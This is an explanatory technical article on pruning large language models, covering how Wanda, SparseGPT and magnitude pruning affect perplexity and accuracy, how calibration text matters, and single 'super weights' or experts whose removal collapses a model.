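Zeroing 30% of the weights of Llama 3.2 1B with Wanda raises its perplexity by less than 20%. At 50% sparsity, Wanda triples perplexity, while magnitude pruning multiplies it by 146. Part of this gap comes from how the removals were spread across the network, rather than how the weights were scored. Borobia and colleagues used one global threshold for magnitude pruning, which can remove a much larger share of some layers than others, while Wanda removed the same share from every row.

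The Gemma rows are less trustworthy. The unpruned model's perplexity of 410 is far too high for a working model of this size, and Borobia and colleagues suspect a mismatch in context length (the amount of text the model receives at once). Gupte and colleagues measured a perplexity of 212 for Gemma 2 2B at 50% sparsity under Wanda, about half of what Borobia and colleagues measured for the intact model, so some difference between the two set-ups evidently affects perplexity more than removing half the weights does.

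The intact Gemma 3 1B's perplexity, 64.2, also looks high next to Llama's 17.7. The two models have different vocabularies, which makes their perplexities hard to compare, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Borobia and colleagues also write that Wanda consistently beats magnitude, but in their table it does worse on Gemma 3 at 20, 30 and 40% sparsity. This is odd because, at 30%, they measured less disturbance to the model's activations under Wanda. I wouldn't rely much on the Gemma 3 comparison until someone repeats it.

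Sun and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, since they removed the same share from every layer under each rule. At 50% sparsity, they measured average accuracy on seven tasks for the first Llama models:

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Llama 65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 66.3% |

The 65B model lost less than a point under either activation-aware rule, whereas the 7B model lost at least five. Wanda performed about as well as SparseGPT here without correcting any weights.

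Su and Wang's results for Llama 3 8B extend to much higher sparsities. The accuracies below are averages over seven multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 36%:

| Sparsity | 0% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, SparseGPT | 70.0% | 69.4% | 68.5% | 65.2% | 58.6% | 46.0% | 37.3% | 34.6% |
| Perplexity, SparseGPT | 6.14 | – | – | – | 15.2 | 40.5 | 203 | 1,100 |
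| Perplexity, Wanda | 6.14 | – | – | – | 23.3 | 124 | 987 | 10,200 |
| Perplexity, magnitude | 6.14 | – | – | – | 338,000 | 1,620,000 | 8,540,000 | 2,350,000 |

With SparseGPT, accuracy barely changes up to 40% sparsity, starts to fall around 50%, and is almost at chance by 80%. With magnitude pruning, the model is already useless at 60%. Its perplexity is lower at 90% sparsity than at 80%, but this doesn't mean the model has recovered, because both values are far worse than guessing every token at random.

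### Llama 2 against Llama 3

A plausible idea is that more heavily trained models tolerate less removal, because longer training puts more of the weights to use. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B look like a good pair for testing it. They are similar in size, but Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. Su and Wang report these results at 70% sparsity:

| Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
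|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, intact | 5.47 | 6.14 |
| Perplexity, SparseGPT | 27.7 | 40.5 |
| Perplexity, Wanda | 72.6 | 124 |
| Perplexity, magnitude | 49,800 | 1,620,000 |
| Accuracy, intact | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy, SparseGPT | 45.4% | 46.0% |

The perplexity of Llama 3 rises by a larger factor than that of Llama 2 under all three rules, which fits the idea, but longer tokens could also produce such a difference. Perplexity is an average per token, and Llama 3 has a vocabulary about four times as large, so its tokens tend to be longer. If pruning raises the loss per word equally in two models, the loss per token rises more in the one with longer tokens. SparseGPT raised the loss per token, calculated as the logarithm of the perplexity ratio, by 1.62 in Llama 2 and 1.89 in Llama 3, and Wanda raised it by 2.59 and 3.00. Both rises are about 16% larger in Llama 3, so the difference would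 disappear if its tokens covered about 16% more text on average.

Magnitude removal produces a wider gap between the models, but the size of that gap means little because the removal wrecked both of them. A perplexity of 49,800 is already worse than choosing at random among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens.

The accuracy results also give the idea little support. SparseGPT lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 24 points and Llama 2's by 21, but Llama 3 started higher. Llama 2 kept about 31% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 36%, and Llama 3 kept about 30%.

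Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the 70B model had about a tenth as many training tokens per weight as the 7B model. Pruning to 70% sparsity with SparseGPT multiplied perplexity by 5.1 in the 7B model, 4.1 in the 13B and 2.8 in the 70B. This fits the idea that more training tokens per weight make a model harder to prune, but it fits equally well with Frantar and Alistarh's finding that larger models tolerate more pruning.

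Jaiswal and colleagues found evidence in the other direction. They trained five copies of BERT-base from scratch, each on between 60 and 100% of a collection of books, and the copies trained on more of the books did better after pruning. However, all five trained for the same number of steps, so the experiment varied the range of text and not the amount of training. Here too, the copies were fine-tuned after pruning.

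None of this shows that heavier training makes a model fragile. Llama 3 also differs from Llama 2 in its data and design, so even a clear difference in tolerance could have several causes. A better test would remove the same share of weights from each of several checkpoints in a single long training run.

### How the calibration text changes what survives

Wanda and SparseGPT both estimate C from a small sample of text, so the choice of text affects which weights they keep. In the two-weight example, the weight of 1.0 had an input with a norm of 0.5. If that input responded strongly to computer code, its norm on a sample of code might be 20. The weight's score would then rise from 0.5 to 20, and if the other input's norm stayed the same, Wanda would delete the weight of 0.1 instead.

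The usual sample is 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, concluded that the choice of sample can substantially affect a compressed model. Bandari and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, found that C4 reliably gives robust models but is not the best choice.

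The effect grows with sparsity. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, using different calibration texts of the same length. They divided each score after pruning by the intact model's score. At 60% sparsity, the retained shares were:

| Calibration text | General | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
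| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mix of general, commonsense, code and maths text | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

After calibration on web text (C4), the model could write almost no working programs. With the mixed sample, it kept about half of its coding score and lost only one point on general ability. Averaged over four task groups, including commonsense, the mixed sample led C4 by 4.6 points at 30% sparsity and 18.8 at 60%. Around the flat part of the curve, the choice of calibration text therefore matters fairly little, because most of the weights that any sample would protect are still there.

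The mixture has a built-in advantage because its four kinds of text match the four kinds of test. But Xu and colleagues kept the test questions out of the calibration text, and they report that the mixture also led on separate benchmarks.

Under Wanda, the mixture led C4 by only 3.8 points at 60% sparsity. One likely reason is that SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to delete and to correct the ones it keeps, so calibrating on code can improve both steps.

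Language matters in a similar way. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, removed half the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct after calibrating on one of seven languages. For three of these languages, the perplexities under Wanda were:

| Calibration language | Arabic text | English text | Swahili text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 13.7 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
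| Arabic | 30.1 | 18.6 | 37.9 |
| English | 44.5 | 16.5 | 42.1 |
| Swahili | 39.0 | 18.8 | 28.7 |

A pruned model performs best in each language when the calibration text is in that language. Calibrating on English worsens performance in Arabic a lot, while calibrating on Arabic has little effect on performance in English. The difference for Arabic is even greater with SparseGPT, which gives a perplexity of 19.1 after calibration on Arabic and 39.8 after calibration on English.

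Lower perplexity in a language didn't reliably bring better scores on question-answering tasks in that language. Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibrating in a language protects the features specific to it, but that pruning damages the features that support knowledge and reasoning in every language, whichever language is used for calibration.

### One model, several knees

The order of deletion and how sparsity is distributed across layers also affect how much pruning harms the model at a given sparsity. Su and Wang modified SparseGPT so that, in certain layers, it first deletes the columns whose removal causes the most error, while many other weights remain to compensate. This lowered the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 203 to 172 at 80% sparsity but made almost no difference at 60%.

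Gupte and colleagues removed 20% of the weights from the earliest layers of Gemma 2 2B and gradually more from later ones, up to 60%, for an average of 50%. Perplexity was 148 under Wanda and 98 under SparseGPT, compared with 212 and 141 when 50% was removed from every layer. They attribute the difference to damage in the early layers carrying over into the middle ones, which are the most sensitive.

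Changing the removal rule can reverse the ranking of two models. At 70% sparsity, magnitude removal gave Llama 2 13B a perplexity of 214 and Llama 2 70B a perplexity of 423, so the larger model looks more fragile. With SparseGPT, the figures were 19.8 and 9.3. The curve of perplexity against sparsity therefore depends on both the model and the removal rule, and a better rule can move the point where perplexity rises sharply to a higher sparsity for the same starting model.

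If removing the smallest weights ruins a model at a sparsity where Wanda does little damage, the steep drop in performance shows only that magnitude pruning removed the wrong weights.

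## One weight whose removal breaks a language model

Wanda and SparseGPT keep the weights they rank as most important, so their curves show little about how a model performs after losing one of those weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed a single weight out of nearly 7 billion in Llama-7B, from Meta's first family of Llama models, and the model could no longer write readable text. They call such a weight a super weight.

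### The experiment on Llama-7B

The weight is in the down projection of layer 2, which is the third layer because the count starts at zero. Yu and colleagues compared the intact model with three altered versions, using seven tasks and two collections of text:

| Version of Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 73.51% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
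| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 0.52% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 69.88% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed, its activation restored | 50.09% | 12.79% | 721 | 476 |

The third row is a control in which Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight. Accuracy fell by less than a point, so magnitude alone doesn't explain why this weight is critical.

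Yu and colleagues' table gives the damaged model an average accuracy of 35.14%, although they write in their introduction that average accuracy effectively falls to zero. Four of the seven tasks offer about four options per question, and two offer two. In the seventh, LAMBADA, the model must produce the last word of a passage without any options. Guessing would therefore average about 29%. The damaged model did slightly better than that overall and scored almost nothing only on LAMBADA.

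### How one weight affects the whole model

The down projection computes each entry of its output as a sum of products:

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ·xₖ

Here xₖ is the activation of neuron k, and Wⱼₖ is the weight from that neuron to entry j of the residual stream. Each feed-forward block in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the stream has 4,096 entries. The super weight connects neuron 7003 in layer 2 to entry 3968. This weight is large, and the neuron can also have an unusually large activation.

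As a made-up example, suppose the neuron's activation is 500, the super weight is 2, and each of the other 11,007 products is 0.01 with a random sign. The super weight's product is then 1,000. The other products mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 1 in magnitude (0.01 × √11,007). The output is therefore close to 1,000 whatever the other neurons do.

Later blocks only add to the residual stream (through what engineers call a skip connection), so the huge value stays there. In Llama-7B it keeps the same position and size through the remaining layers. Zeroing the super weight reduced the value by 75%. Other weights must supply the remaining quarter, so a single term dominates the real sum less than it does in the example.

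Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), but they did not trace them to particular weights. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. It appeared suddenly in the second layer and lasted almost to the end of the model. Massive activations occurred only in entries 1415 and 2533 of the stream, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Yu and colleagues found that the super weight in Llama 2 7B writes to entry 2533, which supports their account of where the activation comes from.

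Sun and colleagues also replaced the massive activations in one layer. In Llama 2 7B, setting them to zero lowered average accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average value over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

The massive activations are therefore almost constant and carry hardly any information about the particular text. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B removes a constant that the later layers were trained to work with, and they fail without it. The model's collapse does not show that the weight held a large share of what the model had learned.

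A constant at one token can affect every other token because of how the model normalises the stream and distributes attention. Before each attention or feed-forward block, Llama models divide the stream by its root mean square. If 4,095 entries are about 1 and one is 1,000, the root mean square is about 15.7. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.06 and leaves the large one at about 64. Later layers then receive nearly the same input at that token, whatever the text was.

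Attention heads in those layers give this token much of their attention, which makes it an attention sink. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, summarise earlier research on why sinks form. A head's attention shares must add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. If it puts most of its attention on a token that yields only small values, it adds almost nothing to the stream. Without the sink, that attention has to go to ordinary tokens, and the head presumably adds unwanted information.

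Zeroing the super weight also changes which words the model predicts. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-7B the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", and the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight zeroed, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold. The intact model somehow suppresses these common tokens, and it does so much less without the super weight.

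### How much of the damage the activation explains

To find out how much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight and then restored the activation to its original value. Average accuracy rose from 35.14% to 50.09%, or 49.94% according to their text. By either figure, restoring the activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

This may overstate the recovery. With the activation restored, the scores on two of the seven tasks, HellaSwag (56.93%) and WinoGrande (70.01%), match the intact model's to the second decimal place. Such a match is unlikely when the scores on the other five tasks are still far below the intact model's, so it may be a copying error. On those five tasks alone, the recovery is 31%. Perplexity recovers even less. Restoring the activation reverses only about 10% of the increase in average loss per token, which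 is the logarithm of perplexity, on either collection of text.

The activation is therefore only part of the cause. One reason is that the super weight multiplies its neuron's activation at every token, but the experiment restored only the massive value.

In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) describe the same jump in activations without singling out a weight. They approximate each layer by a matrix and find that the direction the matrix stretches most predicts the sudden growth of the affected tokens. The two accounts are compatible, because if one entry of a matrix is far larger than the rest, the direction it stretches most lies almost entirely along that entry's input. Wang and colleagues also find that the first token and later tokens reach their large values in different ways, so a single weight may not explain both.

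Changing the size of a super weight does much less than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0 and 3 and found that a modest increase could help slightly, raising Llama-7B's average accuracy from 70.1% to 70.5%. Picking the best of several factors could produce a gain that small by chance, although they saw a similar pattern in other models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) instead reports gains from making the affected token's representation less rigid across layers.

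### Finding super weights

Testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long. Yu and colleagues narrow the search by looking for spikes in the activations:

1. Run one prompt through the model and record the largest input and the largest output of every down projection.
2. Find a layer where both are far above normal.
3. Note which neuron has the input spike and which entry of the stream has the output spike. The weight connecting them is the candidate.
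4. Zero it, run the prompt again, and repeat until the spikes have mostly gone.

In Llama-7B, both spikes were in layer 2, at neuron 7003 and entry 3968, which identifies a single weight.

The search found one super weight each in Llama-7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and two each in Llama-13B and OLMo-1B. It found three in Llama-30B, four in OLMo-7B and six in Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The four in OLMo-7B are in different layers but all write to entry 269. In the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the super weights were in the same positions as in the original models.

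Some compression methods protected these weights before anyone had identified them. AWQ, a method for storing weights with fewer bits, scales up the ones that matter most so that rounding affects them less. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ had multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12.

### Replications, and five models that did not break

In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag of Amazon Web Services repeated the test on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. For five of them they zeroed weights at coordinates that they took from Yu and colleagues, and all five collapsed:

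| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept much more of its accuracy than the others. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to its larger capacity, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are about as large and fell to chance. Another possible reason is that Subramanian's team zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B.

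The other five models were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing two weights in each changed perplexity by less than 0.2% and left accuracy almost the same. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every language model has the weakness.

However, they chose these weights by magnitude and did not search for activation spikes. Yu and colleagues' control had already shown that a model can lose thousands of its largest weights with little harm. The result confirms that magnitude is a poor guide, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not rule out super weights in these five models.

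At least one model that Subramanian and colleagues had found unharmed, Llama 3.2 1B, probably does have weights whose removal breaks it. Su and colleagues ran a spike search on the model and found four candidate weights in layer 1, all attached to neuron 1417. When they zeroed the four and asked the model to solve 3x + 7 = 25, it answered with repeated fragments of words, while a randomly pruned version solved the equation. They give only this example and no test scores.

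For Gemma 2, the null result may be real. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, looked one step earlier in the process, at the weights that produce the large neuron activation in the first place. In the layer where massive activations begin, they picked the five neurons with the largest activations and zeroed the weights going into them. For Llama 3 8B this meant 40,960 weights, or about 0.0005% of the model. They also did the reverse, keeping the weights into these five neurons and zeroing those into all the other neurons in the layer:

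| Model | Perplexity, intact | Five neurons cut off | All the others cut off | Accuracy, intact | Five neurons cut off | All the others cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 105 | 10.2 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.68 | 11,136 | 3.47 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.41 | 1,786 | 2.47 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

The Llama models did much better with only these five neurons working in that layer than with only the others working, even though keeping only the five zeroes thousands of times as many weights. Zeroing the five reduced even the 405B model to about chance, whereas larger models often tolerated more pruning in the smallest-first tests.

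Gemma 2 models lost almost no performance in either test. They still worked when Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights into every neuron in the chosen layer. Oh and colleagues also found no attention sinks in Gemma 2. The model normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may prevent one block from dominating the total. The weakness therefore seems to depend on a model's design.

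A model can also be trained to depend less on these weights without losing accuracy. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 8B by training a small set of added weights. For one version, they also randomly zeroed many of the weights into the five neurons during training, gradually less often. The two versions had almost the same average accuracy when intact, 76.1% and 76.4%, so ordinary benchmark scores would not have distinguished them. After the researchers cut off the top three neurons, the ordinary version fell to 40.3%, but the other still scored 72.7%. With a different method of fine-tuning, random zeroing helped much less, raising accuracy after the damage from 40.4% to 47.7%.

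### Does the choice of prompt matter?

Searching with one prompt works only if the spikes appear regardless of the text. To check this, Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through OLMo-1B. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every sample, while the next most consistent position did so in only 63% of samples.

These nine positions may not all be super weights. They range from layer 1 to layer 12, whereas the two super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-1B are both in layer 1. A recurring spike makes a weight a good candidate, but confirming it requires zeroing the weight and measuring the result.

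The prompt matters more in mixture-of-experts models. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) reports a test by the company Ceramic on several such models. Some activation spikes appeared with the single prompt in Yu and colleagues' code but disappeared when Wesel averaged the activations over 100 varied prompts.

### Critical experts in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model might seem safer, because each token passes through only a few experts. Su and colleagues found that several of these models nevertheless depend on a handful of experts, which they call super experts. They identified them by unusually large outputs from the down projection in the layers where massive activations form, then made the model skip them. Random removal of the same number of experts served as the control, averaged over five runs:

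| Model | Super experts removed | Mean accuracy, intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B can also write out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, removing the three experts cut its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 88.0% to 1.4%. The pruned model kept repeating itself until it reached the length limit.

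The mechanism resembles the one in Llama-7B but spans three layers. The router strongly favours these experts for the first token. Layers 1, 2 and 3 have one each (numbers 68, 92 and 82), and all three add to the massive activation. When Su and colleagues removed them, the massive activation disappeared and the first token lost about 90% of the attention it had received. Removing other experts from the same layers had almost no effect, so altering early layers is not enough to cause the damage.

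The three experts hold about 0.046% of Qwen3's weights, or some 14 million. Su and colleagues then zeroed one weight in each expert. All three weights write to entry 940 of the stream. When asked to solve the equation from the Llama test, the model suggested the right subtraction but then repeated "Wait, no, that's not" over and over.

Wesel traced the damage to single weights in the same three experts. All the mixture-of-experts models in the test had activation spikes, but only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidate weights. One proposed reason is that Qwen3's designers balanced the work of its experts over larger batches of text, which would let individual experts specialise more and might leave fewer backups. Wesel could not test this because it would require training large models both ways.

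The negative results for the other models are weak evidence that they have no super weights. After Wesel zeroed the first candidates, spikes remained in the inputs or the outputs of some down projections but never in both, so the search found no more candidates. The remaining spikes may come from outside the down projections.

The symptoms varied even for Qwen3. Su and colleagues suggest that the damaged model can no longer detect when to stop, which would explain the endless repetition. But at ordinary settings, Wesel's damaged Qwen3 often ended its reply immediately. The gibberish that Wesel quotes comes from a setting that makes unlikely tokens much more probable. The damaged model also scored above chance on a sample of 570 multiple-choice questions, although Wesel had expected it to do no better than guessing.

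### What an ordinary sparsity curve misses

Smallest-first removal almost never reaches a super weight. Yu and colleagues' control implies that the one in Llama-7B is among the model's 7,001 largest weights. With a single threshold for the whole model, an experimenter would have to zero about 99.9999% of the weights before reaching it, long after the model had stopped working. Wanda is even less likely to remove it, because the weight's input is also large. Either curve can therefore stay flat for a long stretch even if deleting one weight would break the model.

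Removing weights from largest to smallest removes the super weight almost at once, but along with many others. Zeroing the largest 1% of Llama-7B's weights would remove about 67 million. If the model collapsed at that point, the curve could not show whether one weight or millions caused it. Yu and colleagues could tell because they removed the super weight and the other large weights in separate tests.

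With random removal, the result depends on luck. Suppose a model has k critical weights, and each weight has a probability s of being in the share that the experimenter zeroes. A given critical weight survives with probability 1 − s, and all k survive with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of hitting at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Experimenters usually zero an exact share of the weights instead of drawing for each one separately, but with billions of weights the difference is negligible. For one, two and six critical weights, the chances are:

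| Share zeroed | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 47% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 98% |

If a model has six critical weights, nearly half the runs at 10% sparsity would remove at least one. Suppose that perplexity is 10 in the runs that remove none of them and 3,500 in the rest. The average over many runs would be about 1,650, far from the result of any single run, and the median would be 10, which hides the collapses. A report of such a test should therefore give the result of each run.

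A small number of runs can also miss the problem. At 1% sparsity with six critical weights, five runs have a 74% chance of missing all six. An experimenter would need 50 runs for a 95% chance of hitting at least one, or 299 runs if there were only one critical weight.

The same arithmetic explains the random controls for Qwen3. Removing three of its 6,144 experts at random has about a 0.15% chance of including any of the three super experts, and five such runs have a chance of about 0.7%. The controls show that a typical expert is dispensable, but they were very unlikely to reveal the exceptions. Removing a random 10% of the experts would have a 27% chance of including at least one super expert.

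The formula gives the chance of a hit, and a hit causes a collapse only if losing any one of the k weights is enough. This is true for Llama-7B, where k is 1. For Phi-3-mini, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed all six weights together, and three of the six connect the same neuron to different entries of the stream. If the model can survive losing one of them, as it might, the 47% overstates the risk. Zeroing each of the six separately, and then each pair, would show whether it can in 21 short runs.

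## The same removal, judged on different tasks

Without its super weight, Llama-7B still did slightly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, but it almost never produced the right last word of a passage. How much damage removing weights appears to do therefore depends on the test. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) offered an early explanation. The researchers removed the smallest weights from several models and found that performance on harder tasks began to drop after fewer weights had been removed. They took this as evidence that small weights hold knowledge needed for hard tasks. The name refers to the large part of the human genome that does not encode proteins, which biologists once called junk but later found to include sequences that regulate genes.

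### Six ways to make a task harder

Yin and colleagues varied difficulty within a single task in four ways and across tasks in two:

| What made the task harder | Test | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples for fine-tuning | GLUE (language understanding) | RoBERTa-Base |
| More answer options, from two to four | MMLU | Vicuna-7B |
| A longer passage around the answer, or no passage | TriviaQA | Vicuna-7B |
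| Fewer worked examples in the prompt, from five to none | MMLU | Vicuna-7B |
| A wider gap between people and the model | PIQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA | Vicuna-13B |
| Writing an answer instead of choosing one | FreebaseQA against MMLU | Vicuna-7B |

The fifth comparison defined difficulty as the human score minus the model's score, divided by the human score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, people score 95% and Vicuna-13B scored 78.35%, which gives a difficulty of 17.5%. Difficulty was 37.6% for HellaSwag and 60.4% for OpenBookQA.

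On the easier versions, the models could typically lose 10 to 15% of their weights with little harm. Vicuna-7B could lose 14% with no drop on MMLU when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none. Wanda and SparseGPT produced the same pattern and preserved performance on the easy tasks more than on the hard ones.

Yin and colleagues measured damage as the change in score divided by the intact score. On multiple-choice tests, this can make a harder version with more options look more fragile than it is. Suppose a model scores 70% with two options and 50% with four, and pruning halves its advantage over guessing in both cases. The scores fall to 60% and 37.5%, which are relative losses of 14% and 25%. The four-option version seems almost twice as fragile only because random guessing scores lower on it.

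### Can fine-tuning undo the loss?

Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa models in four ways. They trained all the weights, froze the small weights and trained the rest, zeroed the small weights and kept them at zero, or zeroed them and let them grow back during training. The two methods that did not zero the small weights did better than the two that did. Freezing 90% of the small weights did no harm on simpler tasks, nor did freezing 70% on harder tasks.

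The original values are therefore useful in themselves, not just as extra parameters for training to adjust. Yin and colleagues also call the loss irreparable, but this test cannot show that, because fine-tuning on one task uses far less text than the 50 billion tokens that repaired the badly damaged model in *Small LLMs*. The test also doesn't show that small weights store knowledge, since later layers may fail only because their inputs have changed.

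### Difficulty, memory or format

Some of the six comparisons change more than difficulty. Taking away the passage in TriviaQA forces the model to answer from memory. FreebaseQA and MMLU differ in their questions and in whether the model writes its answer or picks one.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested memory separately. They pruned OPT and Llama models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT and looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value:

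| Questions | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a passage | Passage or memory | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with a passage | Passage or memory | 60% |
| DissentQA, with a passage that contradicts the facts | Passage only | 70% |

The models had to write an answer in all five tests, so answer format can't explain the range from 30 to 70%. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared larger models with smaller ones that were trained separately rather than made by removing small weights. Memory for facts may therefore be the first ability to decline when a model has fewer weights of any kind.

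Format matters too, though. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers or eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested it on both kinds of task:

| Test | Intact | Eight attention layers removed | Eight feed-forward layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five | 69.3% | 69.8% | 64.3% |
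| Generation, average of five | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths, generated) | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |

Removing whole layers is much cruder than zeroing scattered weights, but He and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they used Wanda to zero half the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's score held up on HellaSwag, where it chooses among given endings, but fell much further on GSM8K.

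Solving maths problems is arguably harder than choosing an ending, so this comparison still doesn't separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. But pruned models also fail on very easy prompts, according to He and colleagues. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to add 48 and half of 48. It answered correctly with four feed-forward layers removed, but with eight removed it mostly repeated the words "and your".

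A cleaner test puts the same question in both formats. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Benchmark Illusion*, testing Qwen3-8B before and after zeroing half its weights with Wanda. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages, each with a passage to read. The model either wrote a short answer or scored four possible answers. They divided each drop in accuracy by how much accuracy the model could lose in that format, which largely avoids the problem with guessing. The average loss was 0.21 when the model wrote an answer and 0.05 when it scored the four options. When the prompt listed the four options but the model still had to write its answer, the loss was 0.10.

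Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still chose it for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had typically dropped only to third or fourth place among about 152,000 tokens. Adding one worked example to the prompt shrank the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili.

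Some of these failures may be changes in wording. Asked when explorers discovered the Azores, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which is vaguer but agrees with the first answer. Wen and colleagues counted the pruned model's answer as wrong because they scored answers by checking for the expected text.

Multiple choice also doesn't hold up better than writing in every model. Among the Qwen3 models, only the 8B and 14B clearly kept their ability to choose answers while getting worse at writing. The smaller ones lost at least as much on multiple choice as on writing. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the small Phi-3-mini showed a larger gap between the two tasks than Qwen3-8B.

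Wen and colleagues' result shows that format has its own effect even when the question stays the same. Writing an answer could still be considered a harder version of the question than choosing one, and in that sense the two explanations overlap. Under either explanation, the measured gap between pruned models can depend on the task format. *ShortOPD* (2026) compares two ways of retraining pruned models, and the better one led by 0.9 to 2.1 points on multiple choice but by 6.4 to 9.0 points on generation.

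### How a small change turns into wrong text

He and colleagues explain the gap by following the effect of pruning through the last steps of the computation:

1. **The residual stream.** Pruning a layer changes the list of numbers h at the current position to h + Δh. He and colleagues compare the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For small changes, the similarity falls short of 1 by about ‖Δh⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²), where Δh⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h. Except in the first and last layers, the change is small compared with h, so the similarity stays high.
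2. **The logits.** He and colleagues found that the logits, the model's scores for the tokens, were about as similar before and after pruning as the lists they came from.
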